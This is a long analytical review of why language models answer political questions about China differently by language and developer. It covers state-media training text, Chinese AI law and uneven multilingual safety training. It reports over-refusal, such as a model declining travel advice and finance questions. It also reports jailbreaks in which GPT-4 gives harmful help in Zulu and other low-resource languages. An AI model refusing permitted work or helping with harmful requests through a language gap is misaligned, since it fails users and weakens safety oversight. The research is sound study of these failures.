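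To test for an effect, the researchers retrained Llama 2 13B, a model from Meta with downloadable weights. They chose it because its training data contained little or no Chinese state media, as Osmonbekov reported in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* (2026). They continued its pretraining separately on three kinds of Chinese text: scripted state media, unscripted state-controlled media and ordinary web text from CulturaX. At ten points, up to 64,000 documents, they asked the retrained model about Chinese leaders and institutions. An automated judge then compared its answer with the original model's and chose the one more favourable to China. Two equally favourable models would each win half the comparisons.

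After only 6,400 scripted documents, the retrained model gave the more favourable answer about 80% of the time when asked in Chinese. After 64,000, its answers could reverse. When asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model said yes, but the retrained model said that China was a democracy and that its socialist system "fully reflects people's democracy".

The 80% figure overstates what scripted text adds, though. According to *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses*, all three kinds of text, including ordinary web text, made the answers more favourable, and scripted media had the strongest effect. Some of the change therefore comes from training on more Chinese text of any kind. The best measure of the scripted text's effect is the difference between its result and that of ordinary text, but this may understate the effect because the ordinary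 text also contains state material.

The retraining also affected answers in other languages. The effect was larger in Chinese than in English, and it spread most to languages with writing systems similar to Chinese, such as Japanese, which share some of the units a model divides text into. This fits the idea that text affects a model mainly, but not only, in the language the text is written in.

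Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* warns that recently added documents influence a model more than earlier ones. Llama 2 was trained on the state articles last and in concentrated form, whereas in a commercial model's training data they are scattered among billions of other documents. The experiment shows that state text can cause more favourable answers, but not how much of the language gap in a commercial model it explains.

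### Commercial models in Chinese and English

Since the researchers could not retrain commercial models, they looked for the same pattern in the models' answers. They wrote 18 question templates, such as whether a named leader is a good leader, and used them to make 828 prompts about leaders, countries and institutions in six countries. Nine people then compared GPT-3.5's Chinese and English answers without knowing which was which. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable in 75.3% of comparisons about China. For the other countries the figure was 52.8%, according to *State Media Influences LLM Responses*, a summary of the research by DeepLearning.AI. A general tendency to be more polite in Chinese would not by itself explain this gap, because it would have raised both figures.

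Automated judges extended the comparison to four American models:

| Model | Chinese answer more favourable to China |
|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 68.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 88.2% |

GPT-4o judged the two OpenAI models and Claude 3 Opus judged the two Anthropic models, so each judge rated some of its own answers. For GPT-3.5, at least, the automated result is close to the human one. The researchers' templates did not create the gap, because it also appeared with 822 political questions that real users had asked ChatGPT in Chinese. On those questions, the Chinese answer was more favourable about 75% of the time for Claude 3 Sonnet and 68% for GPT-4o.

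All four models were out of date by the time the paper appeared in May 2026. The researchers have since repeated the audit with nine newer models: GPT-5.4 and 5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and V4 Pro, and Grok 4 and 4.3. *Model Audit* reports that all nine answered more favourably about China in Chinese than in English. This time a panel of six models judged the answers.

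DeepSeek V4 Pro scored only 0.59, where 0.5 would mean no difference between the languages. All four American models in the table scored higher. DeepSeek V4 Pro's score was low because its English answers were already favourable to China, rather than because it is more even-handed. They described China's political system as a "whole-process people's democracy", which left little room for the Chinese answers to be more favourable.

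A comparison between languages within one model cannot detect this. *Cross-Model Audit* therefore puts all nine models, in both languages, on one scale. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor a strength s and sets the probability that i beats j at

P(i beats j) = sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ)

Here a competitor is one model answering in one language, and it wins when a judge finds its answer more favourable to China. DeepSeek V4 Pro's odds were about 40 times those of the average model. A competitor of strength 40 beats one of strength 1 with probability 40/41, or about 98%.

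This result counts against the claim that the developer hardly matters. If the language of the training text alone determined the answer, DeepSeek V4 Pro should describe China in English much as American models do. Its developer may have used different English text, but then the choice of text matters as well as the language. Lingua Sinica's *Alibaba's AI Bias Problem* reports similar evidence from a single question. The China Media Project asked Alibaba's Qwen in three languages whether negative foreign opinion of China threatens national security, and the English answer followed the Chinese leadership's priorities more closely than the Chinese and Danish answers did.

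When a chatbot searches the web, the text it finds can also influence its answer. In July 2026 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims spread by Chinese state media or pro-China accounts. The chatbots repeated the claims 33% of the time in Mandarin and 24% in English, which NewsGuard attributes to the sources they rely on. For chatbots with web search, a language gap may therefore come from search results rather than pretraining.

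### Beyond China

If state control of the media causes the gap, similar gaps should appear in other countries with controlled media. Waight and colleagues selected 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of a particular language, and asked models about each country's politics in that language and in English. Claude 3 Sonnet's answers were more favourable to the country in its own language than in English 75% of the time for countries in the worst category of press freedom, and 54% of the time for those in the best. The researchers found the same pattern when they repeated the audit with GPT-5.5.

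As they acknowledge, this is only a correlation. Countries with little press freedom may also have less text online, and a model trained on little text about a government in some language may default to bland praise. The retraining experiment makes the training-text explanation more plausible, but it tested only Chinese text.

Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, tested many more languages on a single subject, the war in Ukraine. In September 2026 he had GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rate their agreement with 20 statements in 112 languages. The statements came in ten pairs. In one pair, for example, one statement is that NATO's expansion is to blame for the war, and the other is that Russia's expansionist foreign policy is to blame. Each model rated each statement ten times in each language, for a total of 67,200 responses.

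Chupilkin subtracted average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian statements from average agreement with the pro-Russian ones. The result can range from −100 (entirely pro-Ukrainian) to 100 (entirely pro-Russian).

| Language | Balance |
|---|---|
| Ukrainian | −70.5 |
| Swedish | −53.9 |
| Russian | −45.0 |
| Mandarin Chinese (Simplified) | −42.7 |
| Sango (Central African Republic) | −27.3 |

The models' answers favoured Ukraine in every language, even Russian, but by very different amounts. When Chupilkin matched languages to the countries where they are official, the differences resembled political divisions between countries. The more favourable the answers in a country's official languages were to Russia, the more favourably its public viewed Russia (r = 0.57 across 35 countries), the less it supported Ukraine in United Nations votes (r = 0.38 across 183), and the less aid it gave Ukraine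 relative to its economy (r = −0.71 between favourability to Russia and aid, across 41). All three models showed these relationships.

The pattern is what one would expect if models absorb the views common in each language's text, but Chupilkin did not trace any statement back to training data. Poor understanding could also explain the results for low-resource languages. A model that understands Sango poorly may give middling ratings to both statements in a pair, which moves the balance towards zero and makes the language look relatively pro-Russian. Chupilkin's translations add to this problem because they were automatic, with no independent check that they kept the meaning. Poor understanding is a much less likely explanation for the difference between Russian and Ukrainian.

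### The same language in two scripts

Comparisons between Chinese and English always involve translation. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt, 2025) largely avoided this by comparing Simplified Chinese with Traditional Chinese, the script used in Taiwan and Hong Kong. Each prompt had the same words and grammar in both scripts. Models' training text differs politically between the scripts because mainland censorship affects far more of what people write in Simplified characters.

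They asked seven American models to "tell me about" 1,147 sensitive subjects, including keywords that Chinese platforms censor and the names of political prisoners. They also asked about 491 ordinary nouns as a control, and ran each prompt ten times. ChatGPT mentioned "some tense relations" with the Han majority when asked about the Uyghurs in Simplified characters, but described surveillance, camps and genocide when asked in Traditional characters.

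To compare answers in bulk, Ahmed and colleagues trained a classifier to tell articles in Baidu Baike, a censored mainland encyclopedia, from articles in Chinese Wikipedia. For GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and both Gemini models, it rated more Simplified than Traditional answers as similar to censored text. Llama 3.2's answers also differed significantly on ordinary nouns, so its result may have little to do with censorship. For the two Claude models, the classifier instead flagged many Traditional answers and almost no Simplified ones. On this measure, the clearest evidence for the training-text explanation comes from GPT-4o and the two Gemini models, three of the seven tested.

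Refusals did not follow the same pattern. Ahmed and colleagues counted them when they asked in Chinese, and again when they asked in English for an answer in Chinese:

| Model | Refusals when asked in Chinese, both scripts | Share of these in Simplified | Refusals when asked in English, both scripts | Share of these in Simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1,250 | 58% | 1,386 | 51% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1,582 | 57% | 737 | 43% |
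| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4,201 | 48% | 1,822 | 48% |
| Llama 3.2 | 504 | 47% | 339 | 47% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 502 | 44% | 459 | 37% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2,589 | 42% | 1,270 | 55% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 7,057 | 38% | 2,728 | 48% |
| All seven | 17,685 | 44% | 8,741 | 48% |

If censored text made models refuse, one would expect more than half of each model's refusals to be in Simplified characters. Only GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro showed this pattern when asked in Chinese. Together the seven models refused 9,835 times in Traditional characters and 7,850 times in Simplified. Gemini 1.5 Flash accounts for most of that difference, and without it the counts are 5,443 and 5,185. Gemini 1.5 Flash's figures may also reflect a service filter, because Ahmed and colleagues counted errors from Google's interface as refusals. The largest group of refusals concerned sexual terms, not politics.

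The models had to answer in Chinese whatever the language of the question, yet overall they refused about half as often when the question was in English. This is another difficulty for the training-text explanation, because a habit learned from how people write Chinese should depend less on the language of the question.

### From favourable answers to refusals

Unlike Ahmed and colleagues' counts, most of the evidence for the training-text explanation leaves refusals out. Waight and colleagues' original audits did send refusals to the judges, which usually preferred the answer in the other language, but the newer audits drop any prompt that a model refused in either language. This removed 22.5% of the prompts for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 23.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro in *Model Audit*, and 33.6% for DeepSeek V4 Pro in *Cross-National Audit*. Chupilkin's analysis includes only valid scores. These studies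 show that language changes what models say when they answer, but they don't show that it changes whether models answer.

There is also reason to doubt that pretraining text alone produces many refusals. A state newspaper calls a protest a riot or leaves it out, rather than telling readers that it cannot discuss the protest. A model that imitates such a newspaper will slant or omit facts in the same way, but it will have no examples of explicit refusals to learn from.

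Text missing from the training data does not train a model to refuse either. When a censor deletes a post before a developer collects the page, the training data contains neither the post nor a record of its deletion. If the fact in the post appears nowhere else, the model may produce a false answer or a statement that it lacks the information. Such statements were rare among the refusals that Li and colleagues coded. If the fact also appears in English text, the model may be able to use it in Chinese.

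Chinese-made models can produce some of the facts they withhold. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge* tested DeepSeek-R1-0528, Qwen3.5-397B and MiniMax-M2.5, which all scored below 30% for honesty on censored subjects. They became much more truthful when they were shown several example answers first, or when they had to continue a piece of text instead of replying in a chat. Pretraining consists of continuing text, so if it had caused the censorship, the models should still have censored their answers when continuing text. Later training is therefore the more likely cause in these models.

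Defenders of the training-text explanation reply that post-training may create the tendency to refuse, while pretraining determines which requests trigger it. Suppose a developer trains a model, mostly in English, to refuse help with crimes. If its Chinese training text describes protests as threats to public order, the model may classify a Chinese request for help with a protest as a request for help with a crime. It would then refuse, although nobody trained it to refuse political requests.

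Some evidence fits this reply. Noels and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o refused most often in Chinese. Pan and Xu, in *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China*, found more refusals in Chinese for every model they tested, though refusal rates varied more between developers than between languages. An English-language test suggests that models apply information about a country's laws from their training text. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), by the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, measured how often ten models refused to write flyers and poems criticising political leaders. The models refused 34% of requests about countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% of those about freer countries. In one refusal to criticise Xi Jinping, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick wrote that such criticism could be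 "sensitive or illegal" in China. The Board could not determine the cause, but it suggested both biases absorbed from training data and companies' own assessments of risk, according to PBS's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech*.

The training-text explanation fits the form of replies better than the number of refusals. A model trained on plenty of official Chinese text can imitate that text instead of refusing. That would help explain why Liu and colleagues saw more partial help in Chinese and why Yang and colleagues saw more steering.

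The Future of Free Speech, a research group, argues that companies' design choices are decisive, because training data probably differ little from one model to another. That may explain why two models differ in the same language, but not why one model differs between two languages. If the models did learn from much the same text, that text did not make refusal inevitable, because Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the Oversight Board's requests for political criticism, whichever country they concerned, while other models refused some.

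## The case that the developer and its national law cause the difference

Models may refuse different questions because of the companies that build them and the laws those companies work under. This would explain why two models reply differently to the same question in the same language, which differences between the training text in each language cannot easily explain. Chinese law restricts what an AI service may produce, and a company can comply by training its model to refuse or by adding a filter to the service. If developers and their national laws are the main cause, a Chinese-made model should refuse political questions that an American model answers, even when both are asked in Chinese. The extra refusals should be mostly on subjects that the law restricts, and changing the language should matter much less than changing the developer.

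### What Chinese law requires

China's main rules for chatbots, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, took effect on 15 August 2023. Pan and Xu describe the main requirements in *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China*. Article 4 requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbids content that incites people to overturn the socialist system, endangers national security, harms the nation's image, or undermines national unity and social stability. Under Article 17, a provider must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, before releasing a service that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. The CAC counted 238 services that completed the filing in 2024.

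Providers must also ensure their training data is lawful, and prevent illegal output by screening it and retraining their models. The law can therefore affect the text used in pretraining, what a model learns to refuse in post-training and what a service filter blocks. The legal explanation is hard to separate from the training-text explanation, because a company may have removed a text from the training data to comply with the law.

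The government leaves most of the enforcement to the companies, as it does with social media. Each company monitors its own service, and the CAC monitors the companies and may fine them or shut them down. Pan and Xu cite a Carnegie Endowment report that CAC teams audited models with a strong focus on how they answered politically sensitive questions. From April to July 2025 the CAC also ran a campaign against the "abuse of AI technology". The CAC reported that, during the campaign, the companies BaiChuan and 360 made changes: BaiChuan stopped using questionable data sources, and 360 got better at blocking politically sensitive and pornographic content. This is the most direct evidence that companies change their systems under pressure from the regulator, although it comes from the regulator.

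### Why a company may refuse more than the law requires

An engineer can't tell from a phrase like "harming the nation's image" which questions a model may answer, so the company has to guess what the regulator would object to. Giving a forbidden answer could lead to a fine or a shutdown, which is much worse for the company than annoying one user with a needless refusal.

Suppose that answering a question is worth b to the company, that a forbidden answer costs it F, and that p is the chance that the regulator would object. On average, answering pays only if

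b > pF, or p < b/F

In a hypothetical case where the penalty is a thousand times the gain from answering, the company should refuse whenever the chance of an objection is above 0.1%. If 1,000 questions each carry a 0.2% chance, the regulator would probably object to about two of the answers, yet the company does best to refuse all 1,000. A vague rule and a large penalty are enough to cause this over-compliance, without any further instruction from the state.

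Some refusals involve subjects far from politics. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, it refused, possibly because rocks nearby bear inscriptions praising Mao Zedong. In *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026), Kimi K2.6 rejected 20 questions about companies' financial reports as "high risk" when they came through its maker's own interface, but answered all 20 when they came through an intermediary. Such refusals are rare in ordinary work. Across eight models from Chinese providers, only 18 of 23,736 attempts in the final data ended in a refusal.

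The effect also appears in answers about politics outside China. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (CEIAS, 2026) reports that some Chinese models, when asked about human rights, opposition or ethnic minorities in another country, recited China's official positions instead, sometimes without mentioning the other country at all. CEIAS attributes this to China's content rules. But a model that had only learned to connect "human rights" with official Chinese statements might do the same, so these cases are consistent with over-compliance but don't prove that anyone at the companies weighed the risks.

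### Nine models and 145 questions

The fullest test of the legal explanation is Pan and Xu's study, published in PNAS Nexus in 2026. They compared four Chinese-made models with five American ones on 145 questions about Chinese politics, which they drew from three sources:

- events that the government had censored on social media
- events in Human Rights Watch's reports on China from 2015 to 2022
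- pages that the government had blocked individually on Chinese Wikipedia, before it blocked the whole site in 2015

Each model received every question once in each of 100 separate conversations, in random order. That makes 14,500 answers per model for one full set, although Ernie Bot, from the Chinese company Baidu, did not complete all 100 conversations at every setting. The refusal rates for questions in Chinese were:

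| Model | Developer origin | Year | Refusals in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | China | 2023 | 60% |
| DeepSeek | China | 2025 | about 36% |
| Ernie Bot | China | 2023 | 32% |
| ChatGLM | China | 2023 | 10% |
| Llama2-uncensored | United States | 2023 | 2.8% |
| Llama2 and GPT-4 | United States | 2023 | between 0% and 2.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | United States | 2023 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | United States | 2025 | 0% |

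Pan and Xu identified refusals by searching replies within a 100-character limit for phrases such as "sorry", "I cannot" or "I do not know". This search would miss a long, polite refusal and count an honest admission of ignorance as a refusal. The method agreed with human and model judgements more than 90% of the time. Even if it had mislabelled a tenth of each model's replies, and every error had exaggerated the gap, BaiChuan, DeepSeek and Ernie Bot would still have refused more than the American models, though ChatGLM might not have.

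The Chinese-made models also tended to give shorter answers, even when refusals were excluded. BaiChuan's averaged 172 characters, the fewest of any model. An answer counted as completely inaccurate if it left out the key facts, such as that Gao Yu is a journalist who was arrested. The share of completely inaccurate answers ranged from 8% to about 22% for the Chinese-made models, with DeepSeek the highest, and from 6% to 10% for the GPT models. Pan and Xu left the Llama models out of this comparison because they sometimes replied in English.

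The inaccurate answers took three forms:

| Form | Subject of the question | Reply from a Chinese-made model |
|---|---|---|
| Refutation | Wei Jingsheng, a democracy activist | No official information in China indicates that he is a democracy activist. |
| Avoidance | Internet censorship in China | The government "manages the Internet in accordance with the law". The reply does not mention the Great Firewall, which blocks foreign sites. |
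| Fabrication | Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate | He is "a Japanese scientist" known for work on nuclear weapons. |

The first two replies repeat official positions and would count as steering. The third could be censorship, but a model trained on very little text about Liu might also invent a biography. Pan and Xu acknowledge that some inaccurate answers may come from sparse knowledge. The refusal rates are therefore better evidence for the legal explanation than the fabrications.

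### Language against developer

To test whether training text alone could explain the gap, Pan and Xu asked eight of the models the same questions in English. They asked Ernie Bot only in Chinese. GPT-4o translated the English answers into Chinese for comparison, and people who checked 5% of the translations found no errors.

Models refused more often in Chinese than in English, as one would expect if censored Chinese text contributes to refusals. But the difference between languages within each model was much smaller than the difference between Chinese-made and American models. Asked the same questions in Chinese, DeepSeek refused about 36% of them and GPT-4o refused none. If the query language alone caused the refusals, both models would have refused some.

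The small size of the language effect is less certain. Pan and Xu say that all the models refused more in Chinese, but a model that refuses 0% in Chinese has practically no room to refuse less in English. The American models therefore provide little evidence of how much language can matter, which leaves only three Chinese-made models. Keyword counting is also a bigger problem for this comparison than for the one between developers, because its errors could easily distort a small gap, especially if refusals in one language tend to be longer and more of them exceed the length limit.

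The direction of the language effect also varies. When Liu and colleagues asked newer Chinese-made models for help with political activity in China, the models explicitly refused less often in Chinese than in English. Requests for help may produce a different pattern from requests for facts, or the models may have changed.

A company's choice of training text can also affect its model in every language. When Waight and colleagues retrained a model on Chinese state media, its answers shifted in English too, though less than in Chinese. If a Chinese company trains on more of this text than an American one does, training text causes some of the gap between developers.

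### Less sensitive topics and the date of the rules

Pan and Xu tested whether Chinese-made models might refuse more for reasons unrelated to politics, such as their makers having less computing power or customers who wanted something different. They used 30 of the 145 questions that they considered less sensitive, which excluded dissidents and repressive events. The Chinese-made models refused far less often on these questions, and the gap with the American models narrowed. A general weakness would have raised refusals on these questions too.

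The published comparison sets the 30 questions against all 145, including those same 30, which makes the contrast look smaller than it is. Suppose BaiChuan refused 20% of the less sensitive questions (an invented figure). Since it refused 60% overall, it must have refused about 70% of the other 115:

(0.60 × 145 − 0.20 × 30) / 115 ≈ 0.70

The result is strong evidence against the technical-weakness explanation but very weak evidence against the training-text explanation. Pan and Xu confirmed that a topic was less sensitive by checking that Baidu, a censored Chinese search engine, returned information about it. This check selects topics that Chinese text covers well. A model that refused only because its Chinese training text contained little about a topic would also do better on these.

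The study's last comparison is between models released before and after the Interim Measures took effect on 15 August 2023. The one earlier Chinese-made model, a version of ChatGLM, refused 10% of the questions, while the three later ones refused 32% to 60%. The American models barely changed over the same period. This is consistent with the rules increasing refusals, but ChatGLM is only one model, and its origin in academic research might also explain its low refusal rate. Companies also had reason to censor before 2023, because the Measures extended an existing system of censorship. A stronger test would compare versions of the same models from several companies, released just before and just after the rules.

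### Newer models

Seven of the nine models in Pan and Xu's study date from 2023, so its refusal rates are a poor guide to current models. On 28 September 2026 the German company Aleph Alpha published a benchmark of 967 hand-picked questions on subjects that are politically sensitive in China, from the Tiananmen protests to internet censorship. According to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026), an automated judge sorted the replies into balanced answers, official positions, evasions and refusals. Six models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI gave balanced answers to 17% to 41% of the questions. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 did so for 70% and the French company Mistral's Mistral Small for 92%.

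The two Western models differ from each other by 22 points, nearly as much as the best and worst of the six Chinese models. But even the best Chinese model is 29 points below Claude Sonnet 5. Aleph Alpha sells AI to governments and companies as an alternative to foreign systems, so it gains commercially from showing that Chinese models are biased. Jarvis AI does not give the query language for these figures, so they show a large difference between developers but not how much language adds to it.

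The benchmark also shows that companies restrict answers differently. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused about two thirds of the questions. When asked about censorship in the United States, Qwen 3.6 began with a fairly balanced description and ended by defending China's approach to governing the internet.

In *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, Ozerov (2026) found much the same split in October 2026 after putting hundreds of sensitive questions about China to Chinese, American and other models in several languages. DeepSeek's latest model often refused political questions, but other recent Chinese models rarely did and often endorsed official positions instead. One exception was Zhipu's GLM-5.3 Flash, which answered "Yes" when asked whether China violates human rights, and listed the evidence. If Pan and Xu repeated their refusal count today, some Chinese companies might look almost as open as American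 ones while their models still gave restricted answers.

Ozerov also found that Chinese models' answers changed much more between languages than American models' did. Neither the developer nor the language alone can explain this interaction.

The developer's influence is also visible in English. For *Europe, we have a problem*, Mendès France (2026) collected more than 4,400 answers to sensitive questions in French, English and Chinese. Zhipu's GLM gave propaganda or refused 64% of the time in Chinese. The rate was lower in English, but still 47%. Frank screened 46 models and found refusals specific to sensitive Chinese politics mostly in models from Chinese companies.

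### Separating the law from the rest of the company

Because researchers cannot vary a developer's country, all these studies are observational, and Pan and Xu state that theirs does not establish that regulation causes the refusals. Besides different laws and training data, Chinese and American developers have different customers and may use different tests. China Media Project's *How AI Is Tested for Loyalty* (2025) notes that CMMLU, a standard test of how well models know China, includes a "security study" section with questions on the Chinese military and American strategy. Developers who want a high score have a reason to teach their models such material whether or not the regulator asks for it.

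The small number of companies is another difficulty. Repeating each question 100 times makes the rate for one model precise, but it doesn't add developers, and the American models in Pan and Xu's study are from OpenAI and Meta, plus a modified Llama. Liu and colleagues compared how much more often models refused political requests than harmful non-political ones. The gap was larger in Chinese-made models, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the estimate changed with the models in each group. Their evidence is stronger that Chinese-made models are sensitive to requests about China in particular than that they tend to refuse political requests in general.

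Comparing companies under the same law helps separate the developer's influence from the law's. *Attempting to quantify Chinese bias in open source LLMs* found that Alibaba's Qwen3-32B was far less biased than MiniMax-M2.7, and suggests that Chinese companies have some freedom in how much they censor. If so, the law sets a minimum and each company decides how far to go beyond it. Some of those decisions vary by market. Axios' *Chinese AI models push pro-China views* (2026) reports that one Chinese model had instructions to "avoid any political or sensitive topics" for countries like Kenya and Belgium but not for the United States. Chinese law gives no obvious reason for this difference.

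Another comparison is between the same model on different services. In an early test, ChinaTalk's *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots* found that Baichuan and Alibaba's Qianwen gave different answers on platforms for Chinese users than on Hugging Face, an American site that hosts downloadable models. DeepSeek followed the official line on both its own website and Hugging Face. Training text probably doesn't explain the differences for Qianwen and Baichuan, unless the platforms ran different versions of the models. It is more likely that the companies adjusted their public services in China to the law. The 20 finance questions that Kimi refused through only one route also suggest a filter. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), which tested 19 models on 50 factual claims critical of China, found that providers, rather than the models, did some of the blocking.

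Pan and Xu used programming interfaces rather than consumer apps, so they may have missed some restrictions. When they tried the apps by hand, they found that censorship could also affect a whole conversation or account. Ernie Bot sometimes told the user to change the subject, and the earlier conversation then disappeared from the history. Pan and Xu's refusal rates do not include this kind of censorship.

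Restrictions in the weights, by contrast, can remain after the company no longer controls the model. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* found that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove official guidance from them. Ozerov found that some retrained versions of Qwen leaned less towards Beijing, though the original tendency could reappear. A European company can thus sell a model that behaves as if Chinese law applied to it. In such a case, the model's behaviour depends more on where the weights came from than on the law where the seller is based.

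A model may also acquire political bias from training data that another model generated. Aleph Alpha found the party line in 17% of answers from Nemotron Cascade 2, a model from the American company Nvidia. Jarvis AI reports that DeepSeek and Qwen models produced about 3,500 of the 9.3 million examples in Nemotron's later training. Aleph Alpha suspects that these examples caused the bias, but they make up only about 0.04% of the total. Retraining the model without them would test this.

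Mistral's models are the hardest to explain by national law. When Mendès France asked Mistral Medium in Chinese about the camps in Xinjiang, it denied their existence or answered "no" in 69 of 70 replies. It never did so in French or English, but it gave only ten replies in those languages. American models did so in 2 of 138. In Chinese, Mistral Large 4 refused to write a tweet, a poster or a tribute for the anniversary of the Tiananmen massacre, and sometimes cited Chinese law as its reason. French law prohibits none of these, so the developer's national law cannot be the cause. The model may have learned the behaviour from Chinese text or from the output of Chinese models, in which case Chinese law could still have shaped it indirectly.

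## The case that safety training covers some languages less well

The language of a request also affects refusals on subjects that no government has much reason to censor. In 2023, GPT-4 refused 99% of harmful requests in English but only 17% of the same requests in Zulu. A simple explanation is that developers do most of their safety training in English, and what a model learns from it carries over unevenly to other languages. Censored text and national law are unlikely to explain the gap.

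If weaker safety training in some languages is the main cause, models from every country should show the same weakness, on questions about ordinary crimes as well as politics. The weakness should be worst in languages with little training text, regardless of who governs their speakers. Models should also refuse less often outside English, because their usual mistake should be failing to recognize a dangerous request.

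### GPT-4 in low-resource languages

In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) tested GPT-4 on 520 harmful instructions in English and 12 other languages. They translated the replies into English, and people sorted them into harmful help, refusals and unclear replies, which were nonsense or neither helped nor refused.

| Language | Training text | Harmful help | Refusal | Unclear |
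|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | high | 1.0% | 99.0% | 0.0% |
| Mandarin Chinese | high | 2.7% | 96.0% | 1.4% |
| Bengali | medium | 13.3% | 80.8% | 6.0% |
| Scots Gaelic | low | 43.1% | 45.2% | 11.7% |
| Zulu | low | 53.1% | 17.1% | 29.8% |
| Hmong | low | 28.9% | 4.6% | 66.5% |
| Guarani | low | 16.0% | 18.3% | 65.8% |

The paper's headline figure of 79% is higher than any in the table because it is the share of requests that GPT-4 helped with in at least one of the four low-resource languages.

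Many of the unclear replies only identified the language or translated the request into English. Others repeated the same phrase, or misread a word and answered a different question. Yong and colleagues did not establish whether the unclear replies came from bad translation of the requests or from GPT-4's weak command of the languages.

Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *The Language Barrier*, treated these results as two separate failures: in low-resource languages GPT-4 gave more harmful replies and also more irrelevant ones. They measured each on its own:

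harmful rate = harmful / (harmful + harmless)

following rate = 1 − irrelevant / all replies

In Igbo, 72% of GPT-4's replies were relevant (the following rate), and 38% of those were harmful (the harmful rate). A harmless reply here is one in which the model recognised the danger and declined, so out of every 100 replies, 28 were irrelevant, about 27 were harmful and about 45 were refusals. Across nine low-resource languages, the harmful rate ran from 25% to 38% and the following rate from 65% to 82%. In nine languages with plenty of text, the harmful rate was at most 2% and the following rate at least 98%. GPT-4 also classified the replies, so these figures may include its mistakes, but they agree well with what Yong and colleagues' human readers found.

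### Why an irrelevant reply is not a refusal

Unlike a refusal, which requires the model to recognise that it should not help, an irrelevant reply usually means that the model has not understood the request. Such a model would probably fail on a harmless request in the same way, and its apparent safety may disappear when the developer releases a version that understands the language better.

The choice of how to count these replies can reverse a comparison. Yong and colleagues' figures allow two other refusal rates, one that adds the unclear replies to the refusals and one that leaves them out altogether:

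| Language | Refusals as coded | Unclear replies added | Unclear replies left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scots Gaelic | 45% | 57% | 51% |
| Zulu | 17% | 47% | 24% |
| Hmong | 5% | 71% | 14% |
| Guarani | 18% | 84% | 53% |

GPT-4 looks safer in Hmong than in Scots Gaelic if unclear replies are counted as safe, but Hmong is the worst of the four languages if they are left out. The last column, which equals 100% minus Shen and colleagues' harmful rate, better measures whether GPT-4 refuses what it understands. However, the requests it understood in Hmong may be simpler than those it understood in Scots Gaelic. Because both measures have weaknesses, a study should report all three kinds of reply.

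### Whether more safety training closes the gap

Safety work leans heavily towards English. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), which compares refusals in English and Somali, cites a 2025 survey that reports this imbalance across the research field. The imbalance might suggest that developers only need to add safety examples in the neglected languages.

Shen and colleagues translated the same safety examples into several languages and used them to train Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, in two ways. In supervised training, the model learns to imitate good replies, and in reinforcement learning, it learns from scores that reflect human preferences. They also tested Meta's own chat version of the model.

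| Version of Llama 2 7B | Harmful rate, high-resource languages | Harmful rate, low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 77.4% | 80.4% |
| Supervised training, translated examples | 57.4% | 70.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, translated examples | 66.0% | 78.0% |
| Meta's chat version | 35.6% | 57.0% |

Before any safety training, the two groups of languages were only three points apart. Safety training widened the gap, even though it included translations of the same examples into the low-resource languages. When Shen and colleagues trained the model on a single low-resource language, it did not become safer even in low-resource languages. They concluded that the bottleneck is pretraining, because a model pretrained on very little Igbo text cannot learn much from safety examples in Igbo.

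Poor machine translation of the training examples could have produced some of the same result. But if Shen and colleagues are right, uneven safety training is only part of the explanation, and the amount of pretraining text is the rest. This argument depends on how much text a language has, while the argument about state media depends on the text's political content.

### How a shared refusal direction can still miss dangers

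*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* looks for the cause inside the model. The researchers put 572 translated harmful requests to three small models in 14 languages. The share that each model complied with was lowest or close to lowest in English, and by far the highest in Yoruba:

| Model | English | Russian | Chinese | Korean | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.9% | 3.8% | 11.9% | 29.2% | 82.9% |
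| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.6% | 9.6% | 14.9% | 23.4% | 74.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.4% | 2.6% | 3.1% | 7.9% | 56.6% |

They then computed a separate refusal direction for each language. These directions were nearly parallel, and a direction taken from German, Chinese or Thai also controlled refusals in the other languages. These models therefore seem to have one refusal mechanism for many languages.

What differed was how far apart the harmful and harmless requests lay. The researchers measured this with the silhouette score. For each request, let a be its average distance to requests of its own kind and b its average distance to the other kind. The score is

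s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

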